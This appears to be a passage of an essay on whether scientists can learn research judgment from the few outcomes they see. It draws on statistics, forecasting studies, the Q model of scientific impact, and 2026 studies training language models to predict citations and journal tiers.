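Scientists judge projects on many features at once, including how crowded the topic is, whether the data are clean and whether a good test exists. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and 40 projects can cover at most 40 of them. A judge who instead gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights has only ten numbers to learn. But luck affects every weight, so useless features can seem to matter. If 20 features have nothing to do with success and each has a 5% chance of looking important by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

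Statisticians call this overfitting, which means mistaking random variation in a small sample for real patterns. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* shows how severe it can be in 100 published analyses that searched for links between brain scans and behaviour. Most had fewer than ten observations per feature. That ratio alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the strength of the reported links. Most of the results were compatible with a true link anywhere from moderately strong to nonexistent.

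To limit overfitting, medical researchers often require at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each weight they estimate. By that rule, a scientist with 12 hits in 40 projects could learn the weight of one feature, and the machine learning researcher with about seven hits in 24 projects couldn't learn any. An AI system with 1,500 hits in 5,000 outcomes could learn about 150 weights.

Even this rule may underestimate how many outcomes are needed. In *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) built models from real patient records, adding 50 patients at a time until the predictions became reliable. A model that diagnosed ovarian cancer from seven features typically needed 450 patients, about twice as many as the rule suggests. A model for coronary artery disease had 11 weaker features and needed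 850. Research success is likely also hard to predict, so a model of it would probably need numbers closer to the second model's. At the rates these two models needed, the AI system's 5,000 outcomes would be enough to learn about 45 to 70 weights.

Far fewer examples are enough to find one simple pattern. Jenkins and Quintana-Ascencio (2020), in *A solution to minimum sample size for regressions*, generated artificial data and checked how many points they needed to recognise its shape. Eight were enough when the data had very little noise, and 25 when it had a lot. Two dozen projects might teach a researcher one clear lesson about her field if she was looking for it.

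### What a scientist already knows

These rules all describe a statistical model that starts with no knowledge and learns only whether each case succeeded. A scientist usually also learns why a project failed. Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At a 30% hit rate, learning whether a project succeeded provides 0.88 bits, so 40 projects provide about 35. If she also learns which of 16 equally likely explanations is correct for each project, she gains another four bits per project, for a total of about 195, though only if her explanations are right.

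Prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed even further, as *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows. The paper compared human judges with simple formulas. The equal-weights formula in the table puts every feature on the same scale and adds them up, so using it only requires knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

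| Predicted | Cases | Features | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights learned from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The learned weights beat equal weights only in the study with 861 cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is that learned weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to do better than equal ones. Even random weights beat the judges in all three studies, as long as each had the right sign. So someone who knows which features matter, and in which direction, can skip most of the learning.

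Dawes thought experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each and rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores for the separate features did. Scientists may likewise be better at noticing what is wrong with a proposal than at deciding whether it is worth a year of work.

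An even simpler strategy is to use only the best clue. *Cognitive success* cites simulations in which this tends to beat weighing all the clues when they largely overlap and the learner has seen few cases. Experienced researchers who rely on one question, such as whether anyone would care about the answer, may therefore be using a sensible strategy.

The value of a good prior can also be measured in projects. Suppose a scientist knows that a topic's hit rate is either 20% or 40%. Each hit doubles the odds of 40%, because a hit is twice as likely at that rate. Each miss multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After ten projects with four hits, the odds have grown by a factor of about 2.8 (2⁴ × 0.75⁶). If she started out thinking the two rates equally likely, she should now be 74% confident that the rate is 40%.

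If a supervisor she trusts had already persuaded her that the odds were four to one in favor of a 40% rate over a 20% rate, she would be 92% confident after the same ten projects. When the true rate is 40%, she would need about 13 projects of her own to shift the odds as much as the supervisor's advice did, which is more than she is likely to choose in a decade. Wrong advice shifts her odds just as much, and if the true rate is 20%, she needs about 15 projects to get back to even odds.

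### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who documented the errors of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes among people such as firefighters, set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. How confident the expert feels is a poor guide to whether to trust the intuition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

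Nurses who care for premature babies can often spot an infection before blood tests detect it, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers have plenty of practice but nothing reliable to learn, since a stock's price already reflects any useful public information. Sometimes the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

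Choosing experiments meets both conditions fairly well, because results come quickly and a scientist sees hundreds of them in a decade. Choosing problems is much closer to the cases that worried Kahneman, where feedback on long-term judgments is slow, sparse and ambiguous, and people become overconfident. Judgments about problems can also be self-fulfilling, as in the typhoid story, though more mildly. A professor who believes in an idea may give it her best student and most of the computing budget, then credit her judgment when it works.

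The evidence on scientists as a group is less discouraging. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the occupations where expertise develops, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those where it doesn't. But they think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A physicist who is excellent at solving problems may be no better than her students at predicting which problems will matter in ten years.

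### Two readings of a small count

If a scientist sees only two dozen outcomes in a career, that can support opposite conclusions about how hard it will be for AI to match human research judgment. One conclusion is that human judgment is based on little data and should be easy to beat. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, about as good in 65, and worse in only eight.

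But having seen few outcomes makes people easy to beat only if more data would help. Where outcomes are close to random, a machine with 5,000 examples will also do badly. Dawes quotes a university dean who was unimpressed that a formula's correlation of 0.4 was twice the admissions committee's, because "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that a small improvement was still an improvement, and that nobody had shown the remaining variation to be predictable at all. In AI research, even a small improvement in choosing experiments could be valuable when there are millions to choose from.

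The studies in which formulas predicted better than people also had advantages that research lacks. Kahneman and Klein note that a successful formula needs a good list of features, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Scientists disagree about what counts as a successful project, and in machine learning a list of features may soon go out of date.

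Some scientists seem to choose well despite having seen so few outcomes, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. If so, they either learn a great deal from each outcome or learn mainly from something else, such as papers and mentors. Kahneman and Klein partly support both explanations. They say that people normally find simple, valid clues efficiently when feedback is quick, and that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. They also suggest that experienced fire commanders have learned from many fires they only imagined or talked about.

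If scientists learn a great deal from each outcome, a machine's access to more outcomes counts for less. If they learn mainly from papers, a language model can read the same papers, so it could acquire good judgment with few recorded outcomes, and having thousands might add little.

To decide between these readings, researchers would first need to measure how good human judgment is. They could ask scientists to predict results before anyone has them, then compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as the field's average success rate. If the scientists can't beat the baseline, the first reading is right, at least about human judgment. A scientist's own projects are too few for this test. The Cambridge table implies that telling someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is right 50% of the time takes 389 predictions from each. At ten minutes per prediction, each scientist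 could predict that many of other people's experiments in about 65 hours. Waiting for that many of their own projects would take more than a century and a half.

If scientists beat the baseline, the next step would be to compare people who have read similar papers and had similar mentors but have seen different numbers of outcomes first-hand. If those with 90 outcomes predict much better than those with ten, they probably learned from those outcomes. If the two groups do about equally well, most of their skill probably comes from elsewhere. Following the same people over time would be better, because scientists with poor judgment may be more likely to leave, which would make experience look more useful than it is.

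## Whether scientists' judgment improves as their outcomes accumulate

Scientists who have seen more projects through to a result don't reliably judge research better. A scientist's most cited paper is as likely to come early in her list of publications as late, and senior academics predict experimental results about as well as junior ones. Experience seems to help people who run one kind of experiment many times, but what they learn carries over poorly to other settings.

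### Hit rates over a career

If direct outcomes train judgment, a scientist's later papers should do better on average than her earlier ones. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who studied the careers of eminent artists and scientists, proposed instead that every work a person produces has about the same chance of becoming a hit. Under this "equal-odds rule", a scientist with 40 papers would have about twice as many hits as one with 20, and her hit rate would be about the same at age 60 as at age 30.

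Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found a similar pattern in publication records. A scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the order she published them, which they call the random-impact rule. Montañez reports in *The Science of Success in Science* that the study covered more than 10,000 scientists and that the rule held in all seven of its fields, from biology to economics. A group that large should reveal even a modest general improvement. If nobody improved, half of the best papers would fall in the second half of the sequence, and in 10,000 careers luck would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point.

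*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) repeated the test on 1.2 million scientists, along with film-makers, musicians and book authors. Again, each work in a career was equally likely to be the biggest hit.

The rule is compatible with the old observation that scientists do their best work in mid-career. Wang and Barabási (2021) report in *The Science of Science* that, in a sample of Nobel laureates and inventors, 42% of the great innovations came in the innovator's thirties, 30% in the forties and about 14% after 50. The rule concerns a paper's place in the sequence, and scientists don't publish at a constant rate. If someone publishes ten papers before she turns 35, twenty in the next decade and ten after that, her best paper has a 50% chance of coming from the middle decade even if her judgment never changes.

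Simonton's rule also implies that prolific scientists' papers are no better on average than other people's, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) found that the most productive 10% of scientists also published better papers than the rest. Wang and Barabási point out that scientists who published every year from 1996 to 2011 wrote 41.7% of all papers but 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations, so their papers were about nine times as likely as other people's to pass that mark. However, Janosov and colleagues found almost no connection between how much people produce and the personal factor in their model of impact. Even a strong connection between productivity and quality wouldn't show that practice had improved anyone, because people who are good from the start may publish more.

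### How the Q model separates people from luck

Scientists differ greatly in how much impact their papers have, even if the timing of the best one is random. Sinatra and colleagues explain the differences with a model in which a paper's impact is the product of two numbers:

*S* = *Q* × *p*

Here *S* is the number of citations the paper receives in its first ten years. *Q* belongs to the scientist and is the same for all her papers. The model draws *p* afresh for each paper, from a distribution that everyone in the field shares, and Janosov and colleagues interpret it as luck. They estimate *Q* with a simple formula:

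*Q* = exp(average of log *S* − *μ*)

The constant *μ* is the average of log *p* in the field. Using logarithms stops a single hit from dominating the estimate. Suppose a scientist's five papers have 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 citations. The ordinary average is 31 citations, and the average on the logarithmic scale corresponds to 20. If the last paper had 8,000 citations instead of 80, the ordinary average would be 52 times as high, but *Q* would be only 2.5 times as high. A high *Q* therefore requires consistently influential work. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca* and nothing else of comparable fame, has a *Q* of 4.8, compared with 1,719 for Christopher Nolan.

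According to *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, *Q* is stable during a career and accurately predicts a scientist's total citations and whether she will win prizes. If *Q* measures judgment, this is evidence against the idea that scientists learn judgment from their own projects, because *Q* barely changes after dozens of additional outcomes.

Janosov and colleagues also used the model to estimate how much of the variation in impact comes from luck, *p*. On a logarithmic scale, the variation in impact is the sum of the variation in *Q* and the variation in *p*. The share due to *p* ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to about 56% in astronomy. However, *p* includes everything that varies between one person's papers, so if a scientist usually chooses problems well but sometimes badly, the model counts her bad choices as bad luck.

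*Q* can also be stable across thousands of people while a few of them change a lot, because the average stays flat if some improve and others decline by similar amounts. Suppose a machine learning researcher has 24 papers, and we compare the first 12 with the last 12. If luck makes up 52% of the variation, the margin of error on the change in her *Q* is about 0.83 standard deviations of *Q* in her field. She could rise from the median to nearly the 80th percentile, and her 24 papers would barely be enough to confirm it.

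*Q* is good for ranking scientists, though. After ten papers, about 90% of the differences between their average scores would reflect real differences in *Q*, because luck mostly averages out.

A later study, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), complicates the claim that *Q* stays constant. It concludes that the *Q* model explains differences between people well but doesn't capture how impact changes within a career. Its alternative model adds a hot streak, a period when someone's work has much more impact than usual, and still reproduces the *Q* model's predictions about differences between scientists. Hot streaks show that a scientist's level of success can change, but they begin at random points in the sequence of works and then end, so they don't look like the result of steady learning from outcomes.

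### What citation records can hide

Citation counts depend on more than judgment. Many scientists copy references from other papers. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites an estimate that about 80% of citations arise this way, based on how misprints spread from one reference list to the next. A paper that gets a few early citations will then gather more, whatever its quality. An older model in which scientists cite at random couldn't explain why some people have one influential paper after another, but an upgraded version could. If that version is right, a high *Q* doesn't have to reflect lasting ability.

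Another problem is that *Q* includes papers whose problems someone else chose. When a life scientist applies for faculty jobs, she has probably chosen the problem for only one to three of her papers. Her early *Q* therefore mostly measures her supervisors' choices and her skill at carrying them out. If her *Q* is the same twenty years later, her own choices have done about as well as theirs did, which could mean that her judgment improved a lot.

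Fame should bring scientists' later papers extra citations, which makes it harder to explain away the lack of a rise in citations over their careers. Wang and Barabási describe a comparison between scientists who received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, and close contenders who didn't. The winners' earlier papers gained citations after the appointment, although the papers hadn't changed. Stricter tests suggest that the effect is modest and brief. Still, if well-known scientists get even a few extra citations for their names, and their later papers are cited no more than their early ones, the later papers may be slightly worse.

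Experienced scientists may also attempt harder problems. Suppose a student picks problems that she has a 30% chance of solving. Fifteen years later she could solve the same sort of problem 60% of the time, but she has moved on to harder ones, so her hit rate is still 30%. This is a strong explanation for a flat hit rate if a hit means any success. It is weaker for citations, because solving a harder problem should usually have more influence, and that would raise her *Q*.

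Another version of the argument is that the whole field gets harder. Wang and Barabási describe the "burden of knowledge" theory that each generation has to learn more before it can contribute. The age at which scientists became active in research rose from about 23 at the start of the twentieth century to about 31 at the end. If the knowledge required also grows during a career, a scientist has to keep learning just to maintain her record.

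Better judgment could also increase the number of papers a scientist publishes without improving their quality. William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, suggested that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, and that her output is proportional to the product of her chances at each. At least three of the hurdles involve judgment: finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone who raised her chances at each of these by 25% would publish almost twice as much (1.25³ is 1.95), but her average paper could be no better than before. Astronomers do publish more papers per year as they gain experience, but they also gain co-authors, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from judgment.

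Many people also leave science early. If those with poor judgment are more likely to leave, the ones who stay may have had good judgment from the start and little room to improve, which could explain a record that stays flat over a career. If so, senior scientists as a group should judge better than beginners even if nobody learns. Researchers can test this by asking both groups to make the same predictions.

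### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasting studies avoid most of the problems with citations, because everyone judges the same experiments and the answers arrive within months. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), academic economists predicted how hard people would work at pressing the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. The task had 18 versions, with different payments and other incentives. The economists saw the results of three versions and predicted the other 15.

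The economists' accuracy did not correlate with their academic rank, citations, field or experience with the type of experiment. As a group, the academics predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the same 213 economists' predictions with a straight line drawn between the three results they had seen, based on the assumption that people care only about what they earn. The economists were typically off by about 220 points, where participants typically scored about 2,000, and the line was just as accurate. The economists overestimated the effects of psychology, expecting a two-week delay in payment to lower effort by 71 points when the actual drop was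 25.

With a sample of 213, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.19 between seniority and accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit from experience. More importantly, these economists had probably run few experiments on key-pressing, so most of the outcomes they had seen came from quite different work. Predicting how many keys someone will press also tests only a small part of the judgment needed to choose a research problem.

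The largest study of this kind covers a much wider range of experiments. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics. Some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference. People who were more confident were less accurate.

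A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general were not. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts, describes a panel of more than 90 academic researchers paid to answer its surveys regularly. Researchers who join such a panel are probably more interested in forecasting than most, so their accuracy may come from effort rather than practice.

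### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replication studies repeat published experiments to see whether the results hold up, so forecasting their outcomes is a good test of whether scientists can tell solid work from weak work. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined forecasts for 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, were right 73% of the time, and surveys tracked the results almost as well. So scientists can partly tell which findings are reliable, at least when their forecasts are combined.

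Individual scientists can forecast worse than someone who always says 50%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. If a scientist says 80% and the replication fails, that forecast scores 0.64, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. Bowen found that psychologists predicting whether 44 findings would replicate averaged 0.31. They expected 54% of the studies to replicate, and he estimates the true figure at about 32%.

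Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, made the most direct comparison between beginners and veterans. They asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about replications of experiments on mice. The researchers had published 90 papers on average, about as many as the median scientist who publishes every year for 16 years. Five of the replications had results by the time of the analysis, and all five failed.

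| Group or comparison | What they predicted | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Statistical significance | 0.43 (mean) |
| Trainees | Statistical significance | 0.51 (mean) |
| Researchers | Size of the effect | 0.25 (median) |
| Trainees | Size of the effect | 0.17 (median) |
| Researchers, on studies in their own specialty | Statistical significance | 0.61 (mean) |
| Researchers, on other studies | Statistical significance | 0.52 (mean) |

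The researchers did better than the trainees on one question and worse on the other. Among the researchers, those with a higher h-index (the largest number *h* such that someone has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each) were more accurate, which is some evidence that a longer record goes with better judgment. Researchers did worse on studies close to their own work, though that difference is borderline. Specialists were more optimistic about findings in their own area.

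Because every replication failed, the study's scores can't separate good judgment from general pessimism. A person who gave every replication a 10% chance would have scored 0.01 without knowing anything about cancer. Senior researchers may have learned from experience to distrust published results in general. That is useful, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two promising findings to build on.

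### Where experience helps

The best evidence that seeing outcomes improves judgment comes from people who test nudges, which are small changes in how organisations present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. Several governments have set up nudge units to test them. In one survey, 237 people predicted the results of 126 trials from two American units. On average, the nudges in those trials raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points.

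| Forecasters | Number | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 points |
| Staff of nudge units | 28 | 1.95 points |

The forecast became more accurate with each step up in relevant experience. A scientist could easily see as many outcomes in a career as this involved, which suggests that a handful of results can correct a badly wrong expectation.

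The gains were limited in two ways. Nudge unit staff did much worse when the survey asked about nudges in academic journals, where the average effect was 8.7 points and their median prediction was 3.3. They had apparently learned what happens in their own trials and assumed the same was true elsewhere. Experience also didn't help people identify the better nudges. The median prediction for a particular nudge was only weakly related to its actual effect, and this was about equally true of experienced and inexperienced forecasters.

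Bowen reanalysed the predictions about particular trials and found a smaller benefit from experience. People who had run more than five trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 points, compared with about 3.6 for people who had run none. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, and even the most experienced group predicted clearly less accurately than someone who knew that nudges do very little.

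Predicting zero effect for every nudge was more accurate than the forecasters' predictions in all three nudge studies he examined. In one, 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted the effects of 53 nudges to get people to the gym. They expected an average of 2.5 extra visits a week, but the real figure was about one extra visit every six weeks. However, a rule that gives every nudge the same score can't help a researcher choose which one to test. A forecaster who is far too optimistic about every nudge but ranks them correctly is more useful for that decision. Across DellaVigna and Vivalt's 66 projects, the average forecast was too high but still quite predictive of the actual effect.

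Bowen also defends the experts, arguing that researchers mostly study unsettled questions, so the questions in these forecasting exercises were probably unusually hard, and ordinary expertise may show up better on easier ones.

Experienced scientists may also be better at choosing which studies to run. Replicators with more expertise succeed more often, and *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* attributes this mainly to their choosing studies that were more likely to replicate. Choosing studies is the skill in question here, so this selection effect should not be adjusted away. It isn't clear whether the replicators learned this skill from their own outcomes, and a study that is likely to replicate may also have an unsurprising result.

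The effect of early interruptions also suggests that scientists improve through learning. According to Wang and Barabási, Nobel laureates who lived through either world war between the ages of 20 and 25 were much less likely to produce innovative work between 25 and 30, even though the war was over. If talent depended only on age, the lost years wouldn't have mattered. However, people in their early twenties learn mainly from courses, books and supervisors, so the finding is weak evidence of how much they learn from their own results. Wang and Barabási also distinguish conceptual innovators, such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, from experimental ones, who build up knowledge from experience. An average over all scientists could miss a benefit of experience for the experimental group.

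Choosing nudges seems to be harder to learn than estimating their usual effect, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. The usual effect is a regular feature of the setting, and every trial provides information about it. Which of two letters will work better may vary each time, so more trials don't necessarily reveal a pattern.

### Experienced reviewers

Reviewing other people's papers is a large part of a senior scientist's work, but reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite a review of 48 studies that put reviewers' agreement at a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite work that found neither career stage nor editorial experience made reviewers more reliable. In their own comparison of journal editors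 with junior researchers, agreement among the raters was lower, at 0.03 to 0.05.

Agreement between reviewers is indirect evidence of their accuracy. Suppose half of all papers deserve to be accepted, and each reviewer independently makes the right decision with probability *q*. Two reviewers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and kappa is (2*q* − 1)². Under these assumptions, a kappa of 0.17 means reviewers are right about 71% of the time. If experience raised that to 80%, kappa among experienced reviewers would be 0.36, roughly double. When agreement doesn't rise with experience, accuracy probably doesn't rise much either.

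This reasoning fails if experienced reviewers look for different things. A statistician and a historian of the field may both be right about a paper's flaws and still give it different scores, and specialisation tends to grow with experience. Reviewers also have little opportunity to learn, because they seldom find out whether a paper they rejected turned out to be important, and the later citations of a paper they recommended depend partly on the journal's name. A researcher could review 200 papers in a career and get useful feedback on only a few, so flat reliability is better evidence about reviewing than about what scientists learn from their own projects.

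### Learning from repeated failure

The studies above count outcomes as if everyone learned the same amount from each. Yin, Wang, Evans and Wang (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, asked why some people who fail repeatedly go on to succeed while others keep failing. In their model, someone making a new attempt can reuse parts of earlier ones or start from scratch, and a single parameter sets how many past attempts she draws on. Below a threshold, she tries one unrelated thing after another and doesn't improve. Above it, she refines her earlier work, and her attempts get better and come faster. Two people near the threshold can start with similar abilities and habits and end up with very different results.

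The researchers tested the model on terrorist organisations, startup founders and scientists applying for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. In all three groups, those who eventually succeeded looked much like the others at first. As failures accumulated, only their attempts improved and came at shorter intervals.

The study inferred how people learned from their earlier attempts by looking at the timing and quality of later ones, but other differences, such as money or a supportive department, could produce faster and better attempts too. A grant application is also easier to revise than a choice of problem. A rejected applicant gets written comments within months and can resubmit much the same project, while a scientist whose project has failed after three years usually has to find a new one.

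If the model is right, though, the number of outcomes scientists see in a career doesn't reliably show how much they have learned from them. A scientist who revises her approach after each of ten failures may learn more than one who has 40 failures and starts afresh each time. A comparison of senior and junior scientists would include both kinds, so the averages could show no improvement with seniority even if some senior scientists had learned a great deal.

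## What AI systems have learned from thousands of recorded outcomes

Language models trained on a few thousand labelled papers are better than journal editors at telling which management studies reached the top journals. Without such training, even strong models do poorly at choosing between research proposals. Both results measure how well models predict other people's verdicts, rather than how well they learn how projects turn out. AI agents that run their own experiments see real outcomes, and in 2026 they beat experienced researchers on problems with a clear score.

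### Training on citations and journal records

For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 2.1 million arXiv papers posted through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, keeping a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 training pairs. They trained a model to read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reason in writing, and name the one it expected to have more citations. The model got a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

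In the tests, the model saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to be right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always picking the first paper scores zero. This makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that was probably learning not to favour one position. The larger models started from a more sensible level. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model:

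| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR instead of citations | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The gains held up on papers published after the original models were released, so memorization can't explain them. The gains were still 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor or covered nearly the same topic. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, though by less.

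Gong and colleagues trained models to predict the tier of the journal that published an article, using four tiers assigned by experts in each field. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods, results, or author and journal names. They used 2,094 to 5,593 training pitches per field across eight social sciences. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. Three models in each of the eight fields required about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a high-end AI chip.

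In management, where the models trained on 4,479 pitches, the team also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers to sort the same test pitches:

| Who judged | Share correct | Pitches counted |
|---|---|---|
| General AI models, average of 11 | 31.1% | 120 |
| Junior researchers, average individual | 31.7% | – |
| Editors and board members, average individual | 36.2% | – |
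| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | 103 |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% | 89 |
| Best model trained on journal records | 59.2% | 120 |

The editors' majority vote drew on only about three votes for a typical pitch, because each editor rated eight pitches. Another 31 pitches ended in a tie and were excluded. More votes probably wouldn't have helped much, since the junior researchers cast about 21 per pitch and did no better. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who was accurate.

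The model's score covers all 120 pitches and the editors' score only 89, so the comparison isn't exact. If we treat the two as separate samples, the model's lead of 17.6 points has a margin of error of about 13.5 points. The model was very likely better at this task, but its true lead could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 points.

### How much of the skill came from the labels

The general models did very poorly at sorting pitches into four tiers, but they were fairly good at choosing between two pitches. In 300 head-to-head comparisons, three leading models picked the pitch from the better journal between 74% and 79% of the time. Training on 4,479 examples from the management records raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on these comparisons from 76.0% to 84.3%, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the four-way results suggest.

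The four-way scores were low mostly because the general models rated pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in the same tier. The editors had a milder version of this problem. They agreed moderately well on which pitches were better but set the cutoffs between tiers in different places. Much of what the trained models learned was where the field sets those cutoffs.

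The citation results show the same thing. GPT-5.4, which hadn't trained on Tong's pairs, scored 81.6% on the main test, compared with 82.7% for the best trained model. With 1,000 pairs, a difference that small could easily be chance. In computer science, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 87.5% to 83.5%. Memory may have helped it, since these papers were at least a year old and it could have read work that cited them.

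Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each additional pair helped less. Their smaller Qwen3 model gained 19.2 points. If the relationship held from the first pair, each tenfold increase in data would add about 3.3 points. The first 100 pairs would then have provided a third of the gain, and the last 650,000 only about a sixth.

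Some of the models may not have needed most of the data. About a tenth of the pairs (75,530) come from computer science. Two of the larger models scored about as well across all fields after training on those pairs alone (79.6% and 81.8%) as after training on everything (79.9% and 81.5%). Others scored six to eight points lower with only those pairs, so the data from other fields helped in some cases.

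The models may have learned to recognise the style of certain journals rather than to judge ideas. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would have used them already. But an untrained model has no information about which journals belong in which tier, or which topics and phrasing each one favours, and training could supply it. When the team cut the pitches down to short statements, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it depended heavily on wording. The full GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so what it had learned depended less on wording.

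The lessons also went out of date. A model trained on 3,368 management articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. Standards had risen, so the model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Sourbut's worry that an archive consists mostly of old results therefore applies even in a field that changes more slowly than machine learning.

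### What a label leaves out

Suppose a student spends a year testing whether a new training method makes a language model more honest, and it doesn't. Besides the result itself, she learns how far off her prediction was and probably why the method failed. If she publishes, the paper might get four citations. A model trained on citations learns that papers with abstracts like hers get cited less than others.

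At the central estimate of 1.5 projects per paper, a third of projects never become papers. A model trained on published work can therefore learn which completed projects attracted attention, but its training data includes few projects that didn't work at all.

Tong's judge also gets information that a scientist wouldn't have when choosing a project, since abstracts usually include the results. If one abstract describes a method that halves the cost of training and the other describes a small improvement on one dataset, the first will probably get more citations, and predicting that takes little foresight. The test therefore measures research taste only indirectly. Gong's pitches are a more direct test because they leave out the results. But they are based on finished articles, and researchers usually polish their questions after seeing the data, which they can't do in a real proposal.

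TastyBench shows how much hints of a paper's results could help a model predict its citations. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they collected citations in their first 15 months, then had models compare short descriptions of the papers' methods that left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. When Gemini saw each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525.

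TastyBench was harder partly because it removed the results, but also because all its papers were on one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations. In Tong's main test, the more-cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The models tested on TastyBench are also a year old now, and 38 papers is a small sample.

Gong and colleagues also object that citations take years to build up and partly reflect the authors' networks and the journal's prestige. Their own labels avoid the delay, but they record editorial decisions, which involve plenty of luck. A model trained on those decisions may also learn the journals' documented preference for incremental over novel work. That would be a serious flaw in a research adviser, because good judgment matters most on novel projects.

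### The break-even ratio

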